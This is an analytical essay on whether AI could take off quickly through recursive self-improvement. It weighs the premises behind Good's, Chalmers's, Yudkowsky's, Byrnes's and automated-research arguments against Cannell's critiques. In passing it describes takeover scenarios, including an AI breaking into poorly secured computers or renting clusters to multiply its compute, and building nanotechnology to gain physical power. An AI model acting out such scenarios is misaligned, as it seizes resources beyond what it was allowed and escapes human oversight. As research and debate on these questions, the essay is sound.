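# The assumptions behind arguments for a fast AI takeoff through self-improvement

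## The argument for a fast takeoff and the premises it rests on

AI takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as people to AI far more capable than people. A fast takeoff, which older texts call a "hard takeoff" or "FOOM", lasts from a few hours to about a year. The entry *ai takeoff* on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the early debate took place, gives the range as minutes, days or months. Other writers time a takeoff by its economic effects. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to call a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. His proposal is one of more than two dozen sets of terms that *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects from the literature. Timing a takeoff by capability and timing it by economic output can give different results, since firms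 and governments may take years to put a new technology to use.

The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is self-improvement. An AI that is good at AI research could help make a better AI, which would be better at AI research, so each improvement would help produce the next. The conclusion that this would happen quickly depends on premises about brains, algorithms and the returns to research, and people who reject it often reject different premises.

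### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The worry that machines could quickly surpass people is about as old as electronic computers. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. Good wrongly predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would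 more likely than not be built before 2000. His guess that the first one would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" looks more plausible now than it did for most of the years in between.

Good's argument does not justify the word "unquestionably". If a machine designs machines better than people do, it can make a better machine than people could. It does not follow that the next machine will be as large an improvement, or that the improvements will come faster and faster. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, points out that even the idea that the process repeats is only implicit in Good's text.

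In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rewrote the argument as a series of systems, each designed by the one before it. He found that it depends on a missing premise, which he called the "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because smarter systems need not be better designers, or because returns diminish. To illustrate diminishing returns, Chalmers imagines a 10% gain in intelligence that yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, these gains never raise intelligence more than about 21% above its starting point, however many generations there are.

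A reader can also accept every step of Chalmers's version and still expect a takeoff that lasts a generation. By "soon after" he means within decades, though he thinks years would be a reasonable guess, and even this requires him to assume that the machines run on hardware much faster than brains.

The argument also assumes that skill at designing AI carries over to other tasks. Chalmers shows that it needs only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link from that ability to the ones people care about, such as doing science. It doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. If the link is weak, AI could become extraordinarily good at improving AI while its other abilities improved slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this possibility by distinguishing "narrow" from "broad" capabilities.

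With the unstated steps written in, the argument for a fast takeoff runs as follows:

1. People build an AI about as good as they are at designing AI.
2. That AI, perhaps running as many copies at high speed, designs a better one.
3. The better AI is also a better designer, by enough that the next improvement is at least as large as the last.
4. Each round is short, because most of the gains come from better software and nobody has to wait for a factory.
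5. The series does not stall near the human level, because far better minds are physically possible.
6. AI therefore goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within a year, and possibly within days.
7. The resulting AI can turn its intelligence into control over the physical world, and what follows depends on its goals.

Good's paragraph supplies the beginning and the end of this. Most of the dispute since has been about the middle.

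### Units for computers and brains

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number done per second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of a thousand. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers. Training means adjusting those numbers over many examples until the network performs well, and training compute is the total FLOP this takes.

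Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a method needs to reach a given level of capability. It can rise a great deal without any change in the chips. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

A neuron is a nerve cell that sends brief electrical pulses, and a synapse is a junction through which one neuron's pulses affect another. A human brain has tens of billions of neurons and more than a hundred trillion synapses. Much of learning consists of changes in the strength of these synapses, and the adjustable numbers in an artificial neural network are loosely modeled on those strengths.

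Brains do not do arithmetic the way chips do, so any FLOP figure for a brain is a conversion that depends on how many operations one counts for each event at a synapse. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023), an essay by a critic of the fast-takeoff argument, puts thirty years of brain activity at 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, or about 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s. That hundredfold range is too wide to support precise comparisons between brains and computers.

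### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

In its broad sense, recursive self-improvement means that AI helps make more capable AI, which then contributes more, though many writers mean something stronger. Two researchers at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, sorted recent uses of the term and found that people agreed only that it involves feedback in which a model's capabilities help improve models. Some people count any such feedback, while others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for improvement with no human involvement.

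The AI company Anthropic takes the last of these positions. Its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". The essay also reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Recursive self-improvement is therefore well under way by the loosest definition, although it has yet to begin by Anthropic's.

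Research papers mostly describe a more limited kind of self-improvement than either camp has in mind. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that nearly all describe "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed outside test and people audit the results. They reserve "open-ended" for systems that also change the criteria they use to judge improvements, and found few of those.

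Recursive self-improvement also has an older, narrower meaning that matters more for speed. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who did most to develop Good's argument, was writing in 2008 about an AI that rewrites the algorithm it runs on. Such a system would understand its own workings and could test a change almost at once. Current AI systems have no special insight into their own workings. When they do AI research, they may mostly curate data, tune settings and run experiments, much as human researchers do, so Lermen expects slower feedback. He still expects AI-run research to speed up progress substantially. But anyone who applies a forecast of days, based on the 2008 picture, to automated laboratories needs a separate argument for it.

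Cunningham and colleagues avoid this confusion by asking about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power. Full automation does not guarantee it, because progress at a laboratory with no human employees could still slow down if each new idea were harder to find than the last, or if the laboratory ran short of computing power for experiments. Acceleration could also stop after it starts.

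The most useful definition of an intelligence explosion for discussing speed is AI-driven AI progress that compresses years of advance into months or less. Some authors, including Cunningham and colleagues, use the phrase for a much more extreme case, a mathematical singularity in which capabilities go to infinity at a finite date. Chalmers quotes an example from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, who later marked the essay obsolete. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of work, and the workers are themselves computer programs. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the programs now think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and the whole endless series fits within four years. Nobody seems to expect a literal infinity, and a fast takeoff doesn't require one, only a large enough rise in a short enough time. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains,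 people who use such models expect them to stop matching reality before the critical date, and growth can also be faster than any exponential without having a singularity.

### The six premises

Critics and defenders have drawn up different lists of what the argument assumes. Cannell's has four items, and commenters on his essay denied that a fast takeoff needs them. The following six cover most of the ground:

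1. The brain, considered as hardware, is far from the physical limits on computation.
2. The brain's way of thinking and learning is far from the best possible.
3. Present learning algorithms leave room for large gains that need no new hardware.
4. Human minds fill a small corner of the space of possible minds, which is the set of all designs that could think.
5. Research effort reinvested in AI pays back without strongly diminishing returns.
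6. Superhuman intelligence can quickly gain physical power, for example through molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build products by placing atoms or molecules under programmed control.

The two premises about the brain bear on how far progress can go. If evolution had already built hardware close to the physical limit and filled it with close to the best possible software, an AI of the same size and power supply could not be much smarter than a person. But an AI could be larger. One commenter on Cannell's essay replied that a superintelligence could be a brain as big as a factory. An efficient brain would therefore make superhuman AI more expensive, but not impossible. If the brain were very inefficient, there would be a lot of room for improvement, but we still wouldn't know how quickly anyone could use it.

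Speed depends much more on the premise about present algorithms than on the one about the brain's software, though the two are easily confused. Today's algorithms could be far worse than the brain's, which would leave room for large gains even if the brain's were nearly perfect.

Those gains matter so much because of the generation time, which is how long one round of improvement takes. On the software-only route, AI systems search for better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, and each success lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. Training runs and experiments still take time, but a useful idea can go into the next system as soon as it works. New chips take longer because they have to be designed, manufactured, installed and supplied with power. Anthropic lists chip fabrication and the expansion of the electricity grid among the things that might slow AI progress. The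 fast scenario in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) therefore begins with an AI that rewrites its own software or gets hold of more existing servers, "without the need to build new chip factories first". Renting or stealing servers gives the AI more hardware, but only as much as the world has already built. A takeoff lasting days more or less has to start with software and existing machines. One lasting a year could also use chips already in production, but hardly chips from factories that nobody has begun to build.

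The argument also needs the premise about returns, because room for better software would not be enough if each improvement took far more effort than the one before. This premise is an economic version of Chalmers's proportionality thesis. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad reports that in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in hardware produced only linear gains in performance. How strongly these cases count against the premise depends partly on the scale. Chalmers concedes that his argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of the same measure, so "linear" means little unless we know how much a unit of performance contributes to further research.

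The premise about the space of possible minds has little to do with speed. An AI could improve itself quickly or slowly whether or not it thought like a human. The premise mostly affects what the resulting AI is like, including whether its goals resemble ours, so it belongs to the argument about danger. Yudkowsky used it that way in 2013, arguing from the vastness of mind-design space that an intelligent system could have almost any preferences. He also wrote that a hard takeoff is "not necessarily a bad thing". Cannell doubts the fast takeoff but still thinks AI might end humanity by slowly outcompeting it.

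The last premise, about physical power, concerns what happens once AI is already far ahead of people. If AI became vastly better than people at every intellectual task but depended on human labor and factories for years, that would still be a fast takeoff. Nanotechnology could contribute to self-improvement by supplying faster processors, but in Yudkowsky's scenario it arrives only after the AI has used up the improvements within immediate reach. By then, the AI may already have covered most of the distance between human and superhuman ability.

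## The case for a fast takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the argument, the oldest still in use, starts from an AI that rewrites itself. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects a sudden jump from the discovery of a much better learning algorithm, and he thinks it would come even if the AI did nothing to improve itself. A third version requires only many copies of an AI that can do a researcher's job. An objection that defeats one version may not apply to the others.

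### Yudkowsky's argument from recursion

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued for a "hard takeoff" by asking what happens when a curve of improvement feeds back into itself. He used a bond as an example. If you spend the interest, you receive the same amount every year and your total receipts grow linearly, y = mt. If you use the interest to buy more bonds at the same rate, your income is proportional to what you already own, dy/dt = my, and your holdings grow exponentially, as e^(mt).

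Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to history. In his account, natural selection exerted roughly constant pressure on brains, and they improved at a roughly constant or perhaps slightly accelerating rate. Human brains then stayed the same while working with a stock of knowledge that grew more or less exponentially. People could not use that knowledge to redesign their own brains, but an AI that rewrote its own thinking algorithms could do the equivalent, so he saw no reason to expect progress to follow the same curve once AI took over the research. Either each improvement would yield too little further improvement and the process would stall, or it would yield more than enough and progress would accelerate sharply. He thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if returns diminished at just the right rate, through every change of hardware and method, to produce a smooth rise at a pace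 comfortable for humans.

One reader objected that Yudkowsky couldn't justify ruling out a slow trajectory when he admitted he couldn't calculate the trajectory. Yudkowsky answered with the example of the asteroid Apophis. Even if you can't predict its exact path, you can calculate how small a window it would have to pass through to hit Earth.

That reply depends on the claim that the window is small, which the bond equation doesn't support. The equation gives smooth exponential growth for any positive m. Recursion could mean growth of 5% a year, which doubles y about every 14 years, or 5% a day, which doubles it in two weeks. For a runaway, the growth rate has to start high or rise as the AI improves. Whether it does is a fact about AI research that we can't learn by reasoning about curves.

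Yudkowsky had other reasons for expecting jumps, some of which don't involve recursion. The simplest is a sudden gain in hardware. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors is improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then breaks into poorly secured computers, or earns enough money to rent a huge cluster, and ends up with 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if it uses the new machines so inefficiently that it works only ten times faster, the changes will take five years instead of fifty. Every later improvement also runs on 10,000 times as much hardware, so it's worth more. Yudkowsky added that this works only for an AI that is already improving, so he would not have feared Cyc, a vast hand-written database of common-sense facts, even on a computer the size of the Moon.

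Yudkowsky expected another jump from speed. Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 already ran at two billion cycles a second. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a 2011 list of advantages that machines would have, adds that the brain can't quickly do any calculation that needs more than about a hundred steps in sequence. Yudkowsky suspected that much of the brain's parallel machinery exists to make up for this slowness. If he was right, people already had hardware that could think very quickly and lacked only the program, so the first correct program would think at a computer's pace from the day it ran. He thought the biggest jump would come when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers and so could rewrite both the field's standard textbook and its own code.

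Yudkowsky's 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats all this as a question about investment. You put thinking into getting larger, faster or better-designed brains, and those brains do more thinking. Yudkowsky called the amount of extra thinking you get the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He considered the returns on brain size, speed and population separately, along with one-time gains. A one-time gain can still matter a great deal, as in the hardware example, if it carries the AI past the point where its improvements become self-sustaining.

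He illustrated such a point with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. The reaction dies away if k is below one and grows if k is above one. Fermi's reactor ran at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrive late, from the decay of fission products. If k had been 1.0006 counting just the immediate neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends as much on the time each generation takes as on k. For an AI, better software and rented servers correspond to the immediate neutrons, and new chip factories to the late ones.

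Yudkowsky sketched a future for each range of k. With k below one, the "intelligence fizzle", each step up in ability takes exponentially more computing power, and a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann get little more done than one. With k slightly above one, AI joins the world economy gradually and speeds it up, perhaps until output doubles every month to a year. He attributed this view roughly to the economist Robin Hanson. His argument for a k far above one rests partly on human evolution and partly on economic history, in which farming, science and computers all compounded even though no one could enlarge a brain or speed up a neuron. An AI could reinvest in the size and speed of its own mind, so its growth should be well above the human curve. This is a good reason to expect faster growth than in the past, but it doesn't settle whether the takeoff would last years or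 days.

In the explosive scenario, the AI uses up its quick software and hardware gains, works out how to predict protein structures, orders custom proteins from laboratories that deliver within three days, and builds nanotechnology with them. A specialized system has already learned to predict protein structures without a takeoff. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 statement by the research institute where Yudkowsky works, counts this among the tasks at which AI has overtaken people.

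### The 2025 restatement

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, revised the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. One entry in the supplement is titled *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, and their answer is "Probably." They still use the reactor analogy, but self-improvement is now only one of many things that might push AI past a threshold. Better long-term memory might do it instead, or something nobody is watching for. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a human brain looks much like a chimpanzee's, only three or four times larger, and that nobody knows which change made humans so much more capable. So nobody can say how close AI is to a similar threshold.

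They call a very fast takeoff "decently likely" but say their conclusion, that superintelligence would kill everyone, doesn't depend on it. Their argument requires only that AI keeps getting better until it surpasses us, at whatever speed. A fast takeoff matters to them mainly because it would leave less time to react.

The old premises are still in use. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that brains are far from the physical limits. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire about a hundred times. So even if a machine needed a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural pulse, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person. They note that this comparison covers only the speed of sequential steps. It leaves out the processing that determines whether a neuron fires, and it doesn't show how many chips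 a whole mind would need to run at that pace. MIRI also still holds that evolution has barely begun to explore the possible designs for intelligent minds. For instance, the birth canal limited the size of human brains, while giving an AI ten times the computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips.

Nanotechnology is no longer central to the case for a fast takeoff. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares still guess that a superintelligence could build the kind of machines that the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1992, and that testing them wouldn't take very long. But they say that this guess "isn't critical to the argument", and the takeover story in the book doesn't rely on it.

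MIRI cites the board game Go as direct evidence that AI can pass quickly through the human range. Within about a year, programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started from scratch and surpassed every human player in three days. This shows that AI progress doesn't naturally stop at human ability. It's weaker evidence about the speed of research, because a Go program can play an enormous number of games against itself and learn for certain who won each one, while an experiment in AI research can take weeks and produce a result that people still dispute.

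### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

Like Yudkowsky, Byrnes (2025) expects a sudden jump, but for a different reason. He starts from the limits of large language models, the neural networks at the core of today's leading AI systems, which first learn by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. He thinks nearly all their power comes from this imitation, which quickly brings a model to an impressive level but then leaves it near the limit of what people already know. To take a model further, or into a new line of work, he argues that developers have to gather more data, use more computing power and do more custom engineering.

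A person given an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot will be getting good at using it within hours, with the brain they already had. Byrnes's test for AI that can learn like this is whether it could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human intervention. He doesn't expect a language model to pass at any scale or with any amount of further training, though he says he could be wrong and leaves most of the argument for another occasion.

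Byrnes does expect a different kind of algorithm to pass, one like whatever runs in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. On his account, the cortex consists of about 100 million similar units that start out with random connections and learn nearly everything. Nobody knows how they learn, but a method exists because our brains use it. He argues that it can't be very complicated, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in a genome of some 25,000 genes, along with the instructions for the rest of the body. He calls this method a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and thinks some small group will eventually find it.

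Byrnes guesses that an AI of human ability and speed would need about one gaming graphics card, both to train and to run. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what the language models of 2022 used. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth of that is roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Cannell put thirty years of brain activity at 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. Byrnes's estimate therefore implies that a machine could become as capable as an adult with less computation than the low end of Cannell's range. If he's right, tens of thousands of groups already own enough hardware, and companies could run the new algorithm on a vast scale almost immediately in the data centers they have built for language models.

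Byrnes also expects very little work to separate the first impressive result from superintelligence. A brain-like system would have to learn from nothing, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, whereas a language model starts with a great deal of human knowledge. He therefore thinks most of the difficulty lies in getting a brain-like system to do anything impressive at all. Once it can use language and do useful intellectual work, he thinks, its makers will have solved the hard problems, and a larger, faster or longer-trained version will surpass humans. He guesses that getting from there to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research and two calendar years, and might happen within a single training run. He estimates that the same step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario that also has a fast takeoff but reaches it through language models.

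Byrnes's argument for a fast takeoff doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a rough formula in which the rate at which an AI's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. Most people who expect a fast takeoff from language models think that improvement is hard but that there will be enough AI labor to overcome this. Byrnes thinks improvement will be easy once somebody has the right algorithm, so ordinary human effort will be enough. Self-improvement would shorten an already short takeoff. He disagrees with Yudkowsky on this point, and says the important part is over by the time AI is excellent at AI research.

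Paul Christiano and others who expect gradual progress respond that if speed, size and copying are such easy advantages, developers will use them early to make up for other ways in which AI systems are still worse than people, so AI will approach human ability gradually. Byrnes replies that progress can be gradual only if something stays slow, and he can't see what that would be. I doubt anyone could, since nobody has the algorithm yet and engineering bottlenecks tend to appear only when people start building.

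A more obvious objection is that nobody has found the algorithm after decades of looking. Byrnes answered that simple ideas can stay hidden for a long time, and gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had gone unsolved for generations despite a million-dollar prize. His view of language models as research aids on a par with search engines and code editors looks weaker now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code. The models also don't learn only by imitation. In mathematics and coding they make their own attempts at problems and learn from which ones succeed, which could take them past what people already know. Companies are harder to check than proofs, so this is weaker evidence about his billion-dollar test. If AI built on language models finds the brain-like algorithm before people do, the jump he describes could still follow.

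### Millions of AI researchers on existing chips

The third version of the argument relies on automating AI research and doesn't require an undiscovered algorithm. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that once AI can do all of AI research and development, software progress could become self-reinforcing without additional chips. An earlier essay, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, from the series *Situational Awareness*, explains why this route is attractive: "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research." On this view, robots, factories and the rest of the economy can come later.

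Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the fullest statement of the case in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate AI R&D. They say that the evidence is preliminary and mixed, and that it points to a real possibility of an explosion, though they don't predict one.

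Their mechanism is the software-only route, in which a workforce of AI researchers grows with each round of improvement. Chan and colleagues estimate how large that workforce could be at the start by counting tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is one working day for a person. Dividing the two gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way, while the leading companies employ only thousands. The estimate assumes that AI of expert quality will need no more computing power to run than today's models, and that OpenAI uses all its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for customers.

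A thousand times more researchers would not make progress a thousand times faster. They would duplicate one another's work, and the easy ideas would run out. Chan and colleagues represent this with a standard equation from the economics of innovation. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labor:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labor helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, better software means more labor, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1, each improvement speeds up the next.

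Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, with averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With those averages, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from the current doubling time for training efficiency, about 4.5 months. The next doubling takes 3.4 months and the one after that 2.6. After nine doublings, roughly 17 months in, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at the present pace would take about five weeks.

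Most of the acceleration in this calculation comes late. The loop completes the first nine doublings in 17 months, compared with about 40 months at today's pace, so it saves only about two years. Taken literally, the equation then reaches a mathematical singularity less than two months later. Chan and colleagues say that the model breaks down there and that r must eventually drop below one as software nears its physical limits. Whether the result would be a fast takeoff depends on how long r stays above one after the first few doublings, which we can't determine from past data.

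The estimates of r are uncertain too. For two of the three research areas, the 90% range extends below one, where the loop would fade out. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have depended on bigger computers. Other omissions tend to make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and a somewhat more brilliant AI researcher might be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

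Computing power for experiments may be a bigger obstacle than scarce ideas. If researchers have to test new methods at a scale that grows along with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether tests have to grow this way. Better algorithms might get around the problem, according to Forethought's summary of Eth and Davidson's paper. They have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so successive rounds of research could keep getting quicker. Chan and colleagues are less sure that this is enough, because better algorithms make the largest training runs more efficient by the same proportion. If useful experiments have to keep up with those runs, the bottleneck remains.

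Training also takes time, currently three months or more for a large run. AI researchers could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving a model they already have. The supply of new text on the internet is also growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress past 2028. This limits AI research less than it would limit biology, because an AI can test a change to a training method and see for itself whether it helped.

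Millions of fast, tireless AIs that match the best human researchers would be enough to start the loop, so the argument doesn't need to begin with an AI smarter than those researchers. It also doesn't refer to how efficient brains are. Atom-by-atom manufacturing appears in the paper, but as something an intelligence explosion might later make possible.

### Which premises each version needs

The only premise that all three versions need is that better algorithms can produce large gains on existing hardware. Yudkowsky's version needs the most additional premises. His AI surpasses people by rewriting the way it thinks. If human thinking were already close to the best possible, the AI could gain only in speed, size and number of copies, all of which existing hardware limits. Byrnes can accept that the brain's method is nearly perfect, because his AI uses much the same method with more neurons,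 more speed and more copies. The entries below concern the speed of takeoff, and a premise that a version does not need for speed may still matter to its account of the danger.

| Premise | Yudkowsky (2008, 2013) | Byrnes (2025) | Automated research (2025, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain hardware is far from physical limits | Helpful: faster thinking is one of the main gains | Not needed to reach human level; helpful beyond it | Not needed |
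| The brain's way of thinking is far from the best possible | Needed for a takeoff of days | Not needed | Not needed |
| Present algorithms leave room for large gains without new hardware | Needed | Needed, and on a huge scale | Needed |
| Human minds fill a small corner of the space of possible minds | Not needed; used to argue for danger | Not needed | Not needed |
| Reinvested research pays back without strongly diminishing returns | Needed | Not needed | Needed: r has to stay above one for long enough |
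| Superhuman intelligence can quickly gain physical power | Not needed; used to explain what happens next | Not needed | Not needed |

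## The case against a fast takeoff

Most critics of the fast-takeoff argument expect AI to surpass people, but more slowly. Their reasons vary a good deal, and some are objections to a separate claim, that AI will kill everyone.

### Cannell's four premises

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has spent much of his career on neuroscience, neural networks and graphics chips, set out in 2023 to refute Yudkowsky's whole argument for human extinction. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* he attributes four claims to Yudkowsky:

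1. The brain is inefficient hardware, about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limits.
2. The mind is inefficient software, a mess of special-purpose mechanisms that evolution patched together.
3. Hardware and software therefore both have enormous room for improvement, the hardware mostly through nanotechnology.
4. The space of possible minds is vast and human minds fill a tiny part of it, so an AI would almost certainly be alien to us.

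In the scenario that accompanies these claims, a human-level AI rewrites its own code, develops nanotechnology and kills everyone within days or hours. Cannell thinks all four claims are mostly wrong. He believes that the brain is about as efficient as ordinary computing allows, living cells are already excellent nanomachines, engineers have largely rediscovered the brain's general learning method, and AI trained on human writing ends up thinking much as humans do. If the first two claims fail, he writes, "there is little to no room for recursive self improvement".

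That inference is missing a step, since the first AI as good as a human researcher could still be far less efficient than a brain. Cannell responds in a footnote to his second post that he has found perhaps a few orders of magnitude of possible improvement, and that developers will need much of it just to reach powerful AI. How much they need depends on how they build it. By his own estimate, GPT-4 may have trained on a thousand human lifetimes of experience. An AI that reached human level by training on that much data would still have room to become as data-efficient as the brain.

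### Whether Cannell's list is fair

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he didn't see the claims about efficiency as assumptions. He argued that better hardware was only one of many ways for AI to become much smarter than people, and that huge data centers or faster clock speeds would also work. Other readers pointed out that in Yudkowsky's 2013 report, nanotechnology comes only after the gains from software and existing machines. Cannell answered with a nearby passage in which the AI builds nanotechnology first and superintelligence probably follows, if the AI hasn't reached it already.

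The texts support Habryka on hardware and nanotechnology. The AI in Cannell's passage can already solve scientific problems that defeat every human laboratory, so it far exceeds human ability before it builds anything, whatever we call the next stage. The figure of six orders of magnitude comes from a 2021 text in which Yudkowsky argued that an AI could in principle need much less computation than a brain. That claim gives little indication of how soon anyone will find such a design.

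Cannell has a better case on software, since Yudkowsky's takeoff of days requires ways of thinking far better than ours. The claim about alien minds concerns danger, and Cannell says that if it is wrong, extinction is not the default outcome, whether or not the other claims are true. His list fairly summarizes an argument for extinction, but only about half of it bears on the speed of takeoff.

In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, one reader suggested that the efficiency argument rules out a millionfold improvement on the training hardware before the training run is complete. Cannell largely agreed. The reader concluded that anyone who predicts a sudden gain of more than a hundredfold on fixed hardware must first answer Cannell's argument. This limit still allows a very large gain. Cannell thinks it is obvious that AIs much smarter than humans are coming, mainly because they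 will run faster and use much more power.

### Cannell on hours and days

Cannell's follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, deals with speed directly. He defines "foom" as a jump from the ability of one person to that of human civilization within days or hours, and calls it possible but unlikely. He breaks an AI's power to shape the future, I, into factors:

I = (I/FLOP) × (FLOP/joule) × joules

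The same equation works with dollars in place of joules, and the lower result is the limit. To increase I by many orders of magnitude in a few days, an AI needs much better software, much more efficient chips, or much more energy and hardware. In so short a time, any additional hardware would have to be chips that already exist.

In 2023, Cannell estimated how far an AI could improve itself if it controlled the world's high-end AI chips for a week. He put the stock at under a million chips, each performing about 10^15 FLOP/s. A million would give the AI about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in a week. He assumed training a human-level AI takes between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, and each further level takes ten times as much as the one before. At the high end, the next level needs 10^27 FLOP, which is more than a week provides. At the low end, the AI could train two further levels and get about halfway through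 a third, which Cannell rounds up to three. He doubted any AI could get all those chips, since he guessed only about a tenth were available to rent, and he expected training across scattered machines to work less well than training in one place.

The world has far more AI chips now. The calculation also assumes that every round of improvement requires training a bigger model from scratch. One commenter instead described a laboratory that builds AI researchers as good as its own staff, copies them, and has them mostly adjust and combine existing models. Cannell largely agreed with the first part of that comment but disputed the claim that large training runs would be infrequent, because he thought current models could gain lasting knowledge only through such runs. Another commenter expected improvement by a factor of 10 to 1,000 over six to twelve months. That is still a fast takeoff, though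 much slower than the one Cannell was arguing against, and his argument about hours and days does little to rule it out.

On software, Cannell argues that evolution repeatedly produced the same kind of solution over hundreds of millions of years, and that researchers have now copied it. He concludes that a radically better one must be very hard to find, and that each year without one makes it less likely to exist. He compares AI with video games, where programmers needed only a few years to get nearly all the performance out of each new generation of hardware. Neural networks don't fit that pattern well. The training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, so GPT-2's makers were nowhere near the limit in 2019.

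A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* objected that its argument would also seem to rule out humans pulling so far ahead of other animals. Cannell replies that the rise of humans was the foom. Language let people pass on what they had learned, so knowledge built up across generations, and he thinks this change can happen only once. That is a reason not to expect the same jump again, but it doesn't rule out jumps of other kinds.

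Cannell also says he would take foom more seriously if he saw signs that matching the brain takes less computing power than he thinks, breakthroughs in training across scattered machines, a much larger pool of chips for hire, or faster progress in hardware. Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm would meet the first condition, since it would need only about a fiftieth of the 10^24 FLOP at the low end of Cannell's range. Both think the brain's method is general and fairly simple, but they disagree about whether engineers already have it.

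### Hanson and Christiano on gradual progress

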